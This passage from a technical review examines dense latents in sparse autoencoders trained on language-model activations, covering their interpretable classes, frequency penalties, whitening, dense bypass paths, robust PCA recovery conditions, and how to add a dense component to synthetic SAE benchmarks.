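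But this explains only some of the latents in the class. Others had little effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues speculate that these carry different signals, perhaps the one that marks attention sinks. Latents can also pass the test while lying mostly outside the subspace, because a fraction of 0.2 of the length is only 4% of the squared length. About 50 dense latents passed, but ten dimensions have room for only 20 latents arranged in opposite pairs that are perpendicular to one another, so many of the 50 must share directions within the subspace or point mostly outside it.

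### The first letter of the next token

Another group of dense latents, in the last layer, raises or lowers the logits of tokens that begin with the same letter. To find them, Sun and colleagues multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and listed the 100 tokens whose logits it raises most and the 100 it lowers most. They counted a latent if at least 90% of the tokens in either list start with the same character. In layer 25, 114 latents met this criterion, and 21 of them were dense, which is about 20% of all dense latents in the layer. Their firing rates are modest for dense latents, ranging in the listed examples from 11% for "U" to 16% for "R" and "T".

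The other 93 latents that passed were not dense. Some respond to longer beginnings, such as "Br", and fire on only 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues suggest that these come from feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a broad feature among several narrower latents. If so, whether the first-letter signal appears dense depends partly on how finely the SAE divides it.

The test uses only the latent's output weights, so it doesn't show when the latent fires. The firing rates suggest that these latents do more than predict the next letter. Only a few percent of words in English text begin with "r" or "u", yet the latents for those letters fire on 16% and 11% of tokens. They may fire whenever the letter could plausibly come next, or when the model is making it less likely.

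### Content words and punctuation

In the early layers, many dense latents distinguish words that carry meaning from the rest. Sun and colleagues ran about 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts with grammatical labels, through the model. They then measured how well a token's part of speech predicts whether a latent fires, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. When both the predictor and the outcome are yes-or-no variables, the AUC reduces to

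AUC = ½ [P(in the category | latent fires) + P(not in the category | latent is silent)]

Single categories such as verbs predicted firing poorly. Combining nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one category of "meaningful words" gave an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers, above the class's cut-off of 0.75. An AUC of 0.8 could mean, for example, that meaningful words make up 80% of the tokens on which a latent fires and 20% of those on which it is silent.

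That relationship is clear but has many exceptions. The category is also partly a product of the search, since the team formed it after narrower ones had failed. One opposite pair in layer 2 fits it poorly. One latent fires on meaningful words, but the other fires on proper nouns, which also count as "meaningful", as well as on words like "the" and "in".

Results from a larger model strengthen the evidence for this class. In "Interpretable dense features", a note in Anthropic's April 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Brian Chen and Joshua Batson examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder trained on the company's Haiku model. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks instead of reconstructing its input. Chen and Batson found plausible interpretations for six of the ten features. The densest responds to content words, and others respond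 to newlines, commas, places where a sentence could end, and places where a sentence is unlikely to end.

This transcoder has 30 million features, which should give it ample room to split broad features into narrower ones. Chen and Batson were surprised that interpretable dense features remained, and they suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. They found no pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. Even the two most nearly opposite in meaning, for likely and unlikely sentence endings, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. This doesn't conflict with the results from SAEs, because a transcoder doesn't have to reconstruct both ends of an axis in the activations.

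### The first principal component

The last class is the pair of opposite latents that reconstructs most of PC1. A latent passes the test for this class if its decoder direction has a cosine above 0.75 with PC1. Sun and colleagues could not readily interpret the latents that passed. The test measures only a latent's direction, not its meaning, and the team gives it the lowest priority when a latent passes several tests.

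Half of the models that Delisle and Tan tested had no latent strongly aligned with PC1, so PC1 latents aren't universal. Massive activations are rare, so a PC1 latent that fires on many tokens may instead be reconstructing the offset that centring creates, or variation along PC1 on ordinary tokens.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that latents can also follow principal components simply because an SAE's training objective favours directions with high variance. The paper examines AlphaEarth, a model that represents places on Earth as vectors. The latents that account for most of the reconstruction's energy point along the leading components, and each covers only one end of its component. Such latents can have a clear meaning, as the one for the first component responds to boreal regions.

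### How the classes change with depth

Different classes of dense latents dominate at different depths. In layers 0 to 4 of Gemma 2 2B, the latents that fire on just over 5% or 10% of tokens mostly encode parts of speech. Latents for sentence and paragraph position are also prominent in the early layers. The clearest context-binding pairs come from layers 12 to 17. The first-letter latents are dense only in the last layer, where they and the latents near the unembedding's null directions make up as much as 60% of all dense latents. These changes match the three groups of layers in which Sun and colleagues found similar dense subspaces.

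Since the team explained fewer than half of the dense latents, coverage must be lower in many other layers. Coverage in the middle layers depends heavily on the context-binding class, whose interpretation is the least certain. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also reports dense latents for numeric data, which have no class of their own in the later study.

Evidence from other models supports part of this pattern. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how many consecutive tokens each SAE latent stays active for in two Gemma 2 models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M. The median run grew longer with depth in all five, then levelled off or shortened slightly in the last quarter of the network. Shuffling the tokens' positions within each text removed most of the increase but kept every latent's firing rate the same, so more frequent firing can't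 explain that part of the increase.

They also removed the direction of one long-lasting latent from the activations in a deep layer, which reduced the similarity between activations at different positions by 3% to 13%. Removing a briefly active latent reduced it by at most 0.7%. These measurements cover latents of all firing rates, so they show that deeper signals last longer, but not that the signals are dense or change their meaning between texts.

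### What a generator would have to imitate

The classes call for different additions to a synthetic generator:

| Signal | Kind of variable | What the generator could include |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the text, paragraph or sentence | Continuous | A smooth curve through a few dimensions |
| Uncertainty about the next token | Continuous | One direction with a coefficient that varies on every sample |
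| Content words and punctuation | Frequent on-off | Planted features that fire on more than 10% of samples |
| First letter of the next token | Probably frequent on-off | Planted features that fire on 11–16% of samples, with rarer, more specific versions |
| Context-binding | Depends on the text | A direction with a positive or negative coefficient, or many topic features in a small subspace |
| PC1 | Mostly a rare spike | A large spike on a few samples, plus an offset if the data are centred |

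The generator can produce the on-off signals if their features fire with higher probability, as some of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's planted features already do. It needs a separate dense term to produce the continuous signals.

Context-binding latents can be treated much like other dense latents, because an SAE processes each activation on its own. Suppose a direction's sign separates two topics in every text, but which topic gets the positive sign varies randomly between texts. Over the whole dataset, the sign is then unrelated to any particular topic, and the SAE's training data look the same as if the generator had drawn the sign independently for each sample. An ordinary dense coefficient that takes both signs is therefore enough to test recovery. If these latents instead lie along arbitrary axes through a subspace of topic features, the generator should include those features and no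 dense direction. The steering results fit both possibilities.

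## Penalising, whitening or absorbing the dense part

Dense latents use up a large part of an SAE's sparsity budget, whether or not they have a clear meaning. Researchers have tried to reduce their number by penalising frequent firing, by giving the SAE a small dense component alongside its dictionary, and by whitening the activations, which rescales them so that every direction has the same variance. These methods affect the dense signal differently, so when the number of dense latents falls, the SAE may have lost the signal, divided it among latents that fire less often, or moved it elsewhere.

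### A penalty on frequent firing

*Gemma Scope* (2024) is Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Their training loss includes a penalty equal to λ times the number of latents active on each token. Averaged over tokens, this penalty is λ Σᵢ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of tokens on which latent i is active.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the penalty to make frequent latents more expensive. Their version charges every latent at least in proportion to its firing rate, and adds a charge that grows with the square of the rate. A penalty with these properties is

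λ Σᵢ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

The constant p₀ is the firing rate at which the two penalty terms are equal. The team chose it to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. With p₀ = 0.1, a latent that fires on 30% of tokens has a penalty of 1.2λ, four times the standard penalty, while the penalty for one that fires on 0.1% of tokens is only 1% higher than the standard.

A purely quadratic penalty would be simpler, but it would also discourage rare latents. For n latents,

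Σᵢ pᵢ² = n(p̄² + Var(p))

where p̄ is the average firing rate. If p̄ stays fixed, the penalty is smallest when all latents fire equally often. Smith and colleagues kept the linear term because they wanted to preserve the long tail of rare latents.

In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty removed the high-frequency latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution nearly unchanged. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty, but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

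The team measured interpretability by having a language model explain each latent, then use the explanation to predict the latent's values on new text. Each latent's score was the rank correlation between predicted and true values. The unweighted average score showed no clear pattern, which is unsurprising because so few latents are dense. But if 80 of the 131,000 latents each fire on 20% of tokens and L0 is 64, those 80 account for a quarter of all firings. When the team weighted each latent's score by its firing rate, the new penalty tended to beat the standard one, although Gated SAEs had the best scores at low L0.

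An SAE can score higher without representing the dense signal any better. Suppose two latents with opposite directions reconstruct a Gaussian signal, each firing on half the tokens. If their thresholds rise until each fires on only 10%, neither counts as dense under the usual cut-off, but the pair misses 35% of the signal's variance. The penalty is likely to raise the thresholds in this way because, in these SAEs, its gradient reaches no other parameters.

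The SAE can also replace a dense latent with several rarer ones. Ten latents that share a decoder direction and take turns firing, each on 3% of tokens, can replace one that fires on 30%. Total L0 and reconstruction stay the same, while the penalty falls from 1.2λ to 0.39λ. Smith and colleagues warn that their penalty may just divide uninterpretable latents in this way. In a dense subspace of several dimensions, training a wide dictionary already favours splitting the signal into narrow sectors, and the penalty increases that pressure.

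A reader's comment on the post takes this objection further, arguing that if dense latents are axes of a genuinely dense subspace, splitting them could raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own structure. One of the researchers replied that something like this was quite plausible, and that they had published the penalty as an idea for others to try. They had not tested it on steering or on classifying texts. The penalty requires little beyond tuning one more setting, but it is a poor choice for finding out whether activations contain a dense part, because it suppresses the dense latents that would be evidence of one.

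### Whitening the activations

Whitening was a standard step in sparse coding long before SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, apply it to language models. They compute the covariance matrix of the activations and write it as EDEᵀ, where the columns of E are the principal components and the diagonal matrix D holds their variances. The SAE receives

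y = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ(x − μ)

and its output ŷ is converted back with

x̂ = μ + E D^(1/2) ŷ

Every component of y has variance 1. In practice, a small constant added to each variance stops the division from amplifying components that barely vary too much.

Planted features remain sparse after whitening. Each fᵢ becomes D^(−1/2)Eᵀfᵢ, which has a different length and direction, but its coefficient aᵢ is still zero on the same samples. A dense signal also remains dense, and only its size relative to everything else changes.

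Sarawatula and Klindt trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitening. They evaluated the SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, and averaged the scores over models, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
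| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Cross-entropy score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only one latent, averaged over 35 tasks. The next two tests delete latents linked to a concept and check whether this impairs only a classifier's use of that concept. The cross-entropy score measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations, and a score of 1 means its predictions are no worse.

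The gain in sparse probing is the most convincing because it is about 0.055 for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. The targeted probe perturbation score rose by 372% in ReLU SAEs, but it started close to zero, and whitened ReLU SAEs still scored lower than TopK SAEs without whitening. For TopK SAEs, the changes in the two deletion tests were small and not statistically significant.

Whitening moved the cross-entropy score further from perfect. The shortfall grew from 0.020 to 0.046 in ReLU SAEs and from 0.010 to 0.032 in TopK SAEs, so the damage to the language model's predictions roughly doubled or tripled, although Sarawatula and Klindt describe the loss of fidelity as modest. They suggest that whitening gives equal importance to all directions, including some that may contain only noise.

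That explanation is incomplete, because they convert the output back before computing the reconstruction loss. In terms of the whitened activations, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² = Σᵢ Dᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

so an error along a high-variance component still counts for more. With this loss, whitening barely changes what a TopK SAE is trying to achieve. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, point out that linear maps placed around a TopK SAE are redundant, since its encoder and decoder can absorb them. The main exception is a constraint on the length of decoder directions, which affects which latents win a place in the top k. The improvement in probing must therefore come from that constraint or from a better path through training.

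For a ReLU SAE, whitening also changes the objective, because the L1 penalty then applies in whitened units. If decoder directions have length 1 in those units, reconstructing a given original length along a component with 100 times the variance incurs a tenth of the L1 penalty. This favours representing a high-variance dense signal, although one might expect whitening to do the opposite.

If the loss used the whitened activations directly, whitening would affect a dense subspace very differently. In the earlier example of 768 dimensions, with about 20 planted features active per token and a Gaussian signal of standard deviation 2 along 24 directions, the signal has 49% of the variance before whitening and 24/768, or about 3%, afterwards. After whitening, an active planted feature has a length of about 6, while each dense coefficient has a typical size of 1. A TopK SAE with perfect directions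 and k = 20 would then keep all 20 sparse features, whereas it dropped about six of them before, but it would hardly reconstruct the dense signal.

Sarawatula and Klindt also give a theoretical reason for whitening, based on two planted features in two dimensions. They tried about a million pairs of candidate directions and found that the correct directions gave the sparsest codes only after whitening. When there are no more features than dimensions, and the coefficients are uncorrelated and have equal variance, whitening makes the planted features perpendicular, so each is easy to isolate. Whitening cannot make 2,000 features perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so the argument doesn't apply to superposition. Their simulation also has no dense component.

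Whitening has a clearer benefit in layers where a few directions hold nearly all the variance. Simon and colleagues found that it eliminated the dead latents that centring had left in the DNA model Evo1, and those in every other layer with this problem. But because four components hold 99% of the variance in Evo1, whitening also amplifies an average weak component by a factor of about 300 relative to an average strong one. If the weak components are mostly noise, the revived latents will learn that noise.

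Whitening requires little extra computation. Sarawatula and Klindt estimated the covariance once, from about 33,000 activations for Gemma, and the two linear maps can be merged into the encoder and decoder after training. However, that sample contains only 14 activations per dimension. Even if every direction had the same true variance and the samples were independent, the estimated variances would range from about 0.5 to 1.6 times the true value, so whitening would be approximate.

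Other researchers have since used whitening in different ways. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) whitens the inputs to two kinds of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues learn the linear map together with the dictionary. Their SAE uses the same unit vector to detect a feature and to reconstruct it, so the map is no longer redundant. The SAE beat the available SAEs on SAEBench but improved only marginally on a second set of probing tasks.

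### A dense path beside the dictionary

Neither method gives dense signals a place of their own. Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, add one by placing a small linear bottleneck in parallel with the SAE. In its simplest form, the reconstruction becomes

x̂ = b_dec + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + PQx

Here Q is an r × d matrix that maps the activation to r numbers, and P is a d × r matrix that maps them back to a vector. The numbers can be positive or negative and have no sparsity constraint. The PC1 bypass of Delisle and Tan is a similar path of rank one, but it is fixed in advance, whereas P and Q are learned.

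Deng and colleagues tested the idea on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with r = 24, using BatchTopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size. The path cut the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At the same sparsity, it also improved scores on sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation in both designs. The path has about 110,000 parameters, as many as 24 extra latents would add.

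This is good evidence that most dense latents in that layer reconstruct something low-rank. However, if L0 counts only the latents, the comparison at equal sparsity favours the SAE with the path, because the path adds 24 uncounted numbers on every token. A stricter test would reduce that SAE's L0 by 24 to compensate, as Delisle and Tan reduced L0 by one to account for their bypass.

Deng and colleagues found that the absorbed component consists of the top principal components and the outlier dimensions. Removing it multiplied the language model's cross-entropy by 7.5, whereas removing the top 24 principal components, which span nearly the same subspace, multiplied it by only 2.8. They conclude that the model's computation depends on this component, which they call a computational scaffold.

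Removing the component left Gemma 2 worse than uniform guessing, unless the intact model's cross-entropy was below 1.7, which would be unusually low for ordinary text. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a uniform guess has a cross-entropy of ln 256,000, or about 12.5. A model that had only lost information could still predict uniformly, and doing worse requires confident wrong predictions. This suggests that the removal also pushed activations into a region they never occupy in normal operation. Replacing the component with its average, instead of deleting it, would help separate this effect from the loss of information.

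The gap between 7.5 and 2.8 may have a similar explanation. Principal components describe variation around the mean, so they can miss part of a constant offset. A path trained to reduce reconstruction error will capture any offset that the bias has not learned, and removing the path's output would delete that offset from every token. If the offset is large, a small angle between the two subspaces is enough to cause this difference. PQ also may not be an orthogonal projection, so subtracting PQx can distort the activation in ways that removing principal components does not. Repeating both removals on centred activations, with orthogonal projections, would show whether the gap remains.

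Sparse latents cover the same subspace inefficiently. When Deng and colleagues deleted the 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with it, cross-entropy rose only 2.9-fold. They infer that the dictionary encodes the component redundantly, with many other latents still encoding parts of it.

### Whether the path also absorbs sparse features

The path has no sparsity constraint, so training will use all 24 of its dimensions even if the dense signal has fewer. The extra dimensions will fit whatever else reduces the error, including sparse features. Even with the right rank, the path absorbs the part of each sparse feature that lies within its subspace. For random planted features in 768 dimensions, this matters little at rank 24, but the cosine between what is left of a feature and its original direction falls to 0.93 at rank 100 and 0.71 at rank 384.

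We cannot tell from variance alone how much of what a path absorbs is dense. In Delisle and Tan's tests on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, 64 principal components reconstructed 48% of the variance outside PC1. If that variance were spread evenly, they would reconstruct about 3%. Either dense signals or sparse features that point in similar directions could produce this concentration. Letting each token use its own best 64 components raised the figure to 57%, below the 79% that an SAE reached with 64 active latents.

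Training the path jointly with a sparse dictionary gives it some protection against absorbing sparse features, which principal components lack. Moving a signal that is present on every token into the path frees about one active latent per token, while moving a feature present on 1% of tokens frees only about 0.01. When the two have similar variance, the path should therefore tend to absorb the dense signal. The better probing scores also suggest that the rank-24 path didn't remove most of the tested concepts from the latents, assuming that the classifiers could use only the latents.

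But one of Deng and colleagues' own results shows that the path carries topic information, which a sparse dictionary could in principle represent. They trained a classifier to identify the subject of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic fields. Removing the scaffold reduced the classifier's accuracy from 98.7% to chance, while deleting 2,048 latents aligned with topics had almost no effect. As with the context means in GPT-2, the topic information could be a group of topic features that share a few dimensions or a dense signal from which the topic can be read.

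### When the two parts can be separated

Robust PCA, a method for separating a low-rank matrix from a sparse one, gives precise conditions for a simpler version of this problem. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, start from a matrix M = L + S, where L has low rank and most entries of S are zero. They recover both parts by solving

minimise ‖L‖_* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M

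The nuclear norm ‖L‖_*, the sum of L's singular values, stands in for the rank of L. Similarly, ‖S‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of S's entries, stands in for the number of non-zero entries. These replacements make the problem convex, so an algorithm can find the best solution without getting stuck in a local optimum. For an n × n matrix, setting λ = 1/√n gives exact recovery with high probability, even when a fixed fraction of the entries of M are arbitrarily wrong.

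The guarantee requires that L is not itself sparse. A matrix with a single non-zero entry has rank one and is also as sparse as possible, so nothing determines which part it belongs to. The incoherence condition rules this out by requiring the singular vectors of L to be spread over many coordinates. If U contains the r left singular vectors and eᵢ is the i-th coordinate vector, then

maxᵢ ‖Uᵀeᵢ‖² ≤ νr/n

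for a small constant ν, with similar conditions on the right singular vectors and on how the two sets combine. The sparse part must not be low-rank either. As *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (2010) explains, the proof ensures this by assuming that its non-zero entries are in random places.

Massive activations violate both requirements. They form a rank-one matrix, with one column per token, whose extreme values occupy a few dimensions on a few tokens, so robust PCA has no principled way to assign them to L or S. An offset concentrated in one dimension also violates incoherence, but subtracting the mean removes it without robust PCA.

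Robust PCA also doesn't apply directly to sparse features, because a few active features usually produce a vector with no zero entries. The sparsity is in the coefficients. If the columns of F are the planted features and each column of A holds one token's coefficients, the activations are

X = L + FA

*Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices* (2012) studies this model with a known matrix in place of F. It applies the model to computer networks, where normal traffic is low-rank and rare anomalies are sparse. The same kind of convex program, with ‖A‖₁ in place of ‖S‖₁, recovers both parts under stricter conditions, which suitable random matrices satisfy with high probability. *A Dictionary Based Generalization of Robust PCA* (2019) tests many combinations of rank and sparsity in simulations with 100 × 100 matrices and shows where recovery succeeds for known dictionaries of 5 and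 150 directions.

When the dictionary is known, one requirement is that no feature lies in the span of L. If a planted feature does, any amount of its contribution can move into L without raising L's rank. Random features meet this requirement because only a small part of each lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

An SAE has to learn the dictionary, and this creates an ambiguity that is present for every feature. Let the columns of V span the dense subspace, and let c and a be one token's dense and sparse coefficients. For any matrix B with r rows and one column per feature,

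Vc + Fa = V(c − Ba) + (F + VB)a

Both sides have the same rank and sparsity, but on the right every planted feature is shifted by an arbitrary vector in the dense subspace. Knowing the dictionary F rules out these alternatives, but when F is unknown, low rank and sparsity determine at most the part of each feature perpendicular to the subspace. Learning F also makes the problem non-convex, so training may not find the best solution.

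Two dimensions are enough to see the failure. Let the dense direction be v = (1, 0) and the planted feature f = (0.6, 0.8). On a token with c = 1 and a = 2, the activation is

1·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)

The direction (0, 1) gives an equally good account:

2.2·(1, 0) + 1.6·(0, 1) = (2.2, 1.6)

The same replacement works on every token, and the sparse coefficient is non-zero on the same tokens in both versions. Reconstruction is perfect and the F1 score for firing is 1, but the learned direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the planted one.

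These solutions are equally good under TopK. With unit-length directions, an L1 penalty is lower for the wrong one, because its latent value is 1.6 instead of 2. In general, the penalty is smallest when the learned direction is perpendicular to the dense subspace. A linear path often leads to the same result. It could read c correctly here with the vector (1, −0.75), which has a dot product of 1 with v and 0 with f. With 2,000 features in 768 dimensions, there is usually no such vector that has a dot product of 0 with all of them, so the path picks up part of the sparse signal.

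Statistical assumptions can remove the ambiguity. If the dense coefficient is uncorrelated with the sparse one in the true generator, then c − ta is uncorrelated with a only when t = 0. A penalty on correlations between the path and the latents could therefore favour the planted direction. But it would favour the wrong one if the two signals are correlated, for example when the dense signal encodes position and a topic feature tends to appear late in a text.

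## Adding a dense part to a synthetic generator and scoring recovery

After adding a dense part to a generator, an experimenter still knows every component exactly and can score recovery exactly. Few published generators include a dense part, and those that come closest add one component on its own.

### What published generators contain

SynthSAEBench plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a constant bias of length 0.5 in a random direction, while the activations have an average length of 28. At their learning rate, an SAE's decoder bias could learn this offset in about 60 steps. The sparse sum of features has a larger mean than this offset because its coefficients are never negative. By a rough estimate from the published settings, the mean activation has a length of about 5, which gives a γ of about 0.2, compared with 8 to 15 in some layers of ESM3.

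The benchmark also uses a "low-rank" correlation matrix of rank 25, which only affects which features fire together. It adds no low-rank component to the activations, and varying its rank from 1 to 100 made almost no difference to the results. The benchmark does contain frequent on-off features. Firing probabilities follow a power law from 40% down to 0.05%, so about 15 features exceed the usual 10% threshold, but even the most frequent one supplies less than 1% of the variance.

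The library behind the benchmark has no setting for a dense subspace either. According to Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, the library multiplies the coefficients by the feature vectors and adds the bias. Users can supply a function that rewrites the coefficients, so they could add 24 extra feature vectors and give them Gaussian coefficients on every sample. But the built-in scores would then treat those 24 arbitrary axes as features the SAE should find.

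Korznikov and colleagues use only the sparse sum, without bias or noise, and neither version of their data has a dense feature. Marks and colleagues' earlier generator is also purely sparse, and its features fire on about 7% of samples on average.

A synthetic generator can produce dense features even when no dense part is added explicitly. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) plants between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active per sample. In its most unequal setting, a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. With 3,072 features, keeping about 60 active then requires the top few to fire on nearly every sample and about 90 to fire on more than 10%. Existing SAE designs recovered less as the frequencies became more unequal. But the same change makes rare features rarer and common ones denser, so the experiment can't show which of these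 effects reduced recovery.

| Generator | Added offset | Dominant direction | Dense subspace | Highest firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench | Length 0.5 | None | None | 40% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | None | None | None | 0.6% or 6.3% |
| Marks and colleagues | None | None | None | About 7% on average |
| Choi and colleagues | None | None | None | From 0.5% to nearly 100% |
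| Simon and colleagues | γ from about 1 to 50 | None | None | 5% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | None | None | A plane shared by 20 sparse features | 8% |

### How the omission spreads

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE design that fails when every feature is a linear direction is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument holds without a dense part, because adding one would probably make the task harder. The omission matters more when researchers use the benchmark to rank designs or check other measurements, since the ranking could change once SAEs have to use part of their sparsity budget on a dense signal.

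*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses SynthSAEBench to check the tests in SAEBench, which researchers run on SAEs for real models. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data, covering five designs and seven values of L0, and built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests. A test passes if SAEs that recover more planted features score higher on it.

Sparse probing did well, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between recovery and the accuracy of a classifier that uses four latents. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting, which deletes ten latents. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 with ten latents deleted but −0.64 with 500. Chanin recommends avoiding the last two tests and thinks the most reliable test is a version of sparse probing with more datasets.

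Results on Gemma-2-2B also count against the two deletion tests. When the tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as training continued, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. But the evidence that good sparse-probing scores reflect correct features depends on the generator, because it requires known features. Much of the support for whitening and for Deng and colleagues' dense path comes from sparse probing. Both methods change how an SAE handles dense signals, but the generator used to validate sparse probing has almost no dense signals.

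Sparse probing might well miss the damage that a dense signal does. Its classifier learns a separate threshold for each latent, so it doesn't penalize a latent for firing too often as long as the latent fires more strongly when its feature is present. Dense interference could produce that kind of latent. Nobody has tested this, and results of this type can depend heavily on the generator. Across variants of SynthSAEBench, the correlation between recovery and spurious correlation removal at its usual setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin notes that some of this range is noise, because each variant had only one seed.

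Leaving out the dense part can also affect SAE designs. In the LessWrong post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, an AI agent runs in a loop to find designs that score better on SynthSAEBench. Such a search does not select for designs that handle a dense signal well.

### Setting the size of each component

The fuller generator from the first section was

x = μ + Vc + Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ + ε

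It is simplest to choose the sparse part first and leave it alone. Let S² be its variance, d the number of dimensions, and r the rank of the dense subspace, with independent Gaussian coefficients of standard deviation s. The remaining settings then follow in order:

1. Choose the dense part's share w of the combined dense and sparse variance. Its variance is D² = S²w/(1 − w).
2. Choose the rank. The standard deviation along each axis is s = D/√r.
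3. Choose the overlap ρ, the fraction of each planted feature's squared length that lies in the dense subspace. Build the feature as fᵢ = √(1 − ρ)·gᵢ + √ρ·Vuᵢ, where gᵢ is a random unit vector perpendicular to the subspace and uᵢ is a random unit vector with r entries.
4. Choose γ. The offset's length is γ times the square root of the total variance, including the noise.

Measurements from real models give only rough guidance. Position in GPT-2 takes up about 9 to 13 dimensions and perhaps 7% of the variance, and Deng and colleagues' path in Gemma has rank 24. The overlap is unknown, so ρ should cover a range.

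The dense signal's typical interference with a planted feature is s√ρ. For random features, ρ averages r/d, so the interference is D/√d at any rank. An experimenter can therefore change the rank while holding the dense variance and the interference fixed, as long as ρ changes in proportion to r.

Massive activations need a separate term because they are rare. On a fraction p of samples, the generator adds a vector of length ℓ along one further direction. If T is the variance of everything else, a PC1 share of w₁ requires

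ℓ² = w₁T / ((1 − w₁)·p(1 − p))

This term is best switched on in separate runs, because at the shares Delisle and Tan measured (0.70 or more) it would mask the effect of the other settings.

### An illustrative specification

The numbers below extend the example used in earlier sections. They are an illustration, not a fit to any model.

| Component | Setting | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 2,000 in 768 dimensions, each present on 1% of samples with coefficient 2.25 | 100 |
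| Dense subspace | Rank 24, standard deviation 2 along each axis | 96 |
| Overlap | ρ = 24/768, or 0.031, the average for random features | – |
| Noise | Standard deviation 0.05 in each dimension | 2 |
| Offset | Length 14, perpendicular to the dense subspace, so γ = 1 | 0 |
| Spike, in separate runs only | Length 424 on 1% of samples, for a PC1 share of 90% | 1,780 |

A TopK SAE with 2,048 latents has room for one latent per planted feature and 24 opposite pairs for the dense subspace. On average, 20 planted features are active, and fewer than 1% of samples have more than 32. The SAE therefore has enough active latents to represent both parts of nearly every sample when k = 56, but usually too few when k = 32.

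The next table changes one setting at a time. The last column gives s√ρ, for comparison with a coefficient of 2.25.

| Setting | Values | What stays fixed | Dense interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ | 0, 1, 8 | All other components | 0.35 |
| Rank | 1, 5, 24, 100 | Dense variance of 96, with ρ = r/768 | 0.35 |
| Dense share | 7%, 49%, 90% | Rank 24, ρ = 0.031 and γ = 1 | 0.10, 0.35, 1.1 |
| Overlap ρ | 0, 0.031, 0.2 | Rank 24 and dense variance of 96 | 0, 0.35, 0.89 |

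Two of these changes have side effects. Raising ρ to 0.2 also raises the typical cosine between planted features from 0.036 to about 0.05. Raising γ from 1 to 8 also lengthens the offset from 14 to 113. γ determines how many latents start dead, and the offset's length determines how slowly the bias learns it, so a single series can't separate the two effects.

A second series could follow an experiment in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), which shifts every activation along the mean direction but keeps the overall size of the inputs the same. In that experiment, the fraction of units that were dead after training rose with the offset. With this method, raising γ from 1 to 8 would lengthen the offset by only 40%, from 14 to about 20, but would shrink the sparse coefficients to about 18% of their size at γ = 1. If recovery falls by a similar amount in both series,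 the ratio is probably the cause. If it falls much more in the first, the offset's length is the more likely cause.

### Error inside and outside the dense subspace

Because the generator fixes V, the error splits exactly into two parts. With P = VVᵀ and e = x − x̂,

FVU_in = E‖Pe‖² / E‖P(x − x̄)‖²

FVU_out = E‖(I − P)e‖² / E‖(I − P)(x − x̄)‖²

Total FVU can be low even when an SAE loses the sparse features, because it reconstructs a dominant component well, as in the first section's example. Total FVU can also be high even if the SAE recovers every planted feature. With a 49% dense share, an SAE that reconstructs everything outside the subspace and nothing inside it has a total FVU of 0.5. Reporting FVU_in and FVU_out separately prevents both misreadings. In runs with a spike, P should include the spike's direction, for the same reason that Delisle and Tan report content FVU.

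An SAE that has not yet learned the offset adds the same error to every sample's reconstruction. The squared length of the average error, ‖E[e]‖², measures this shared error. Without this measurement, we couldn't tell whether features that seem to be missing might instead reflect a bias that is slow to train.

### Matching sparse features
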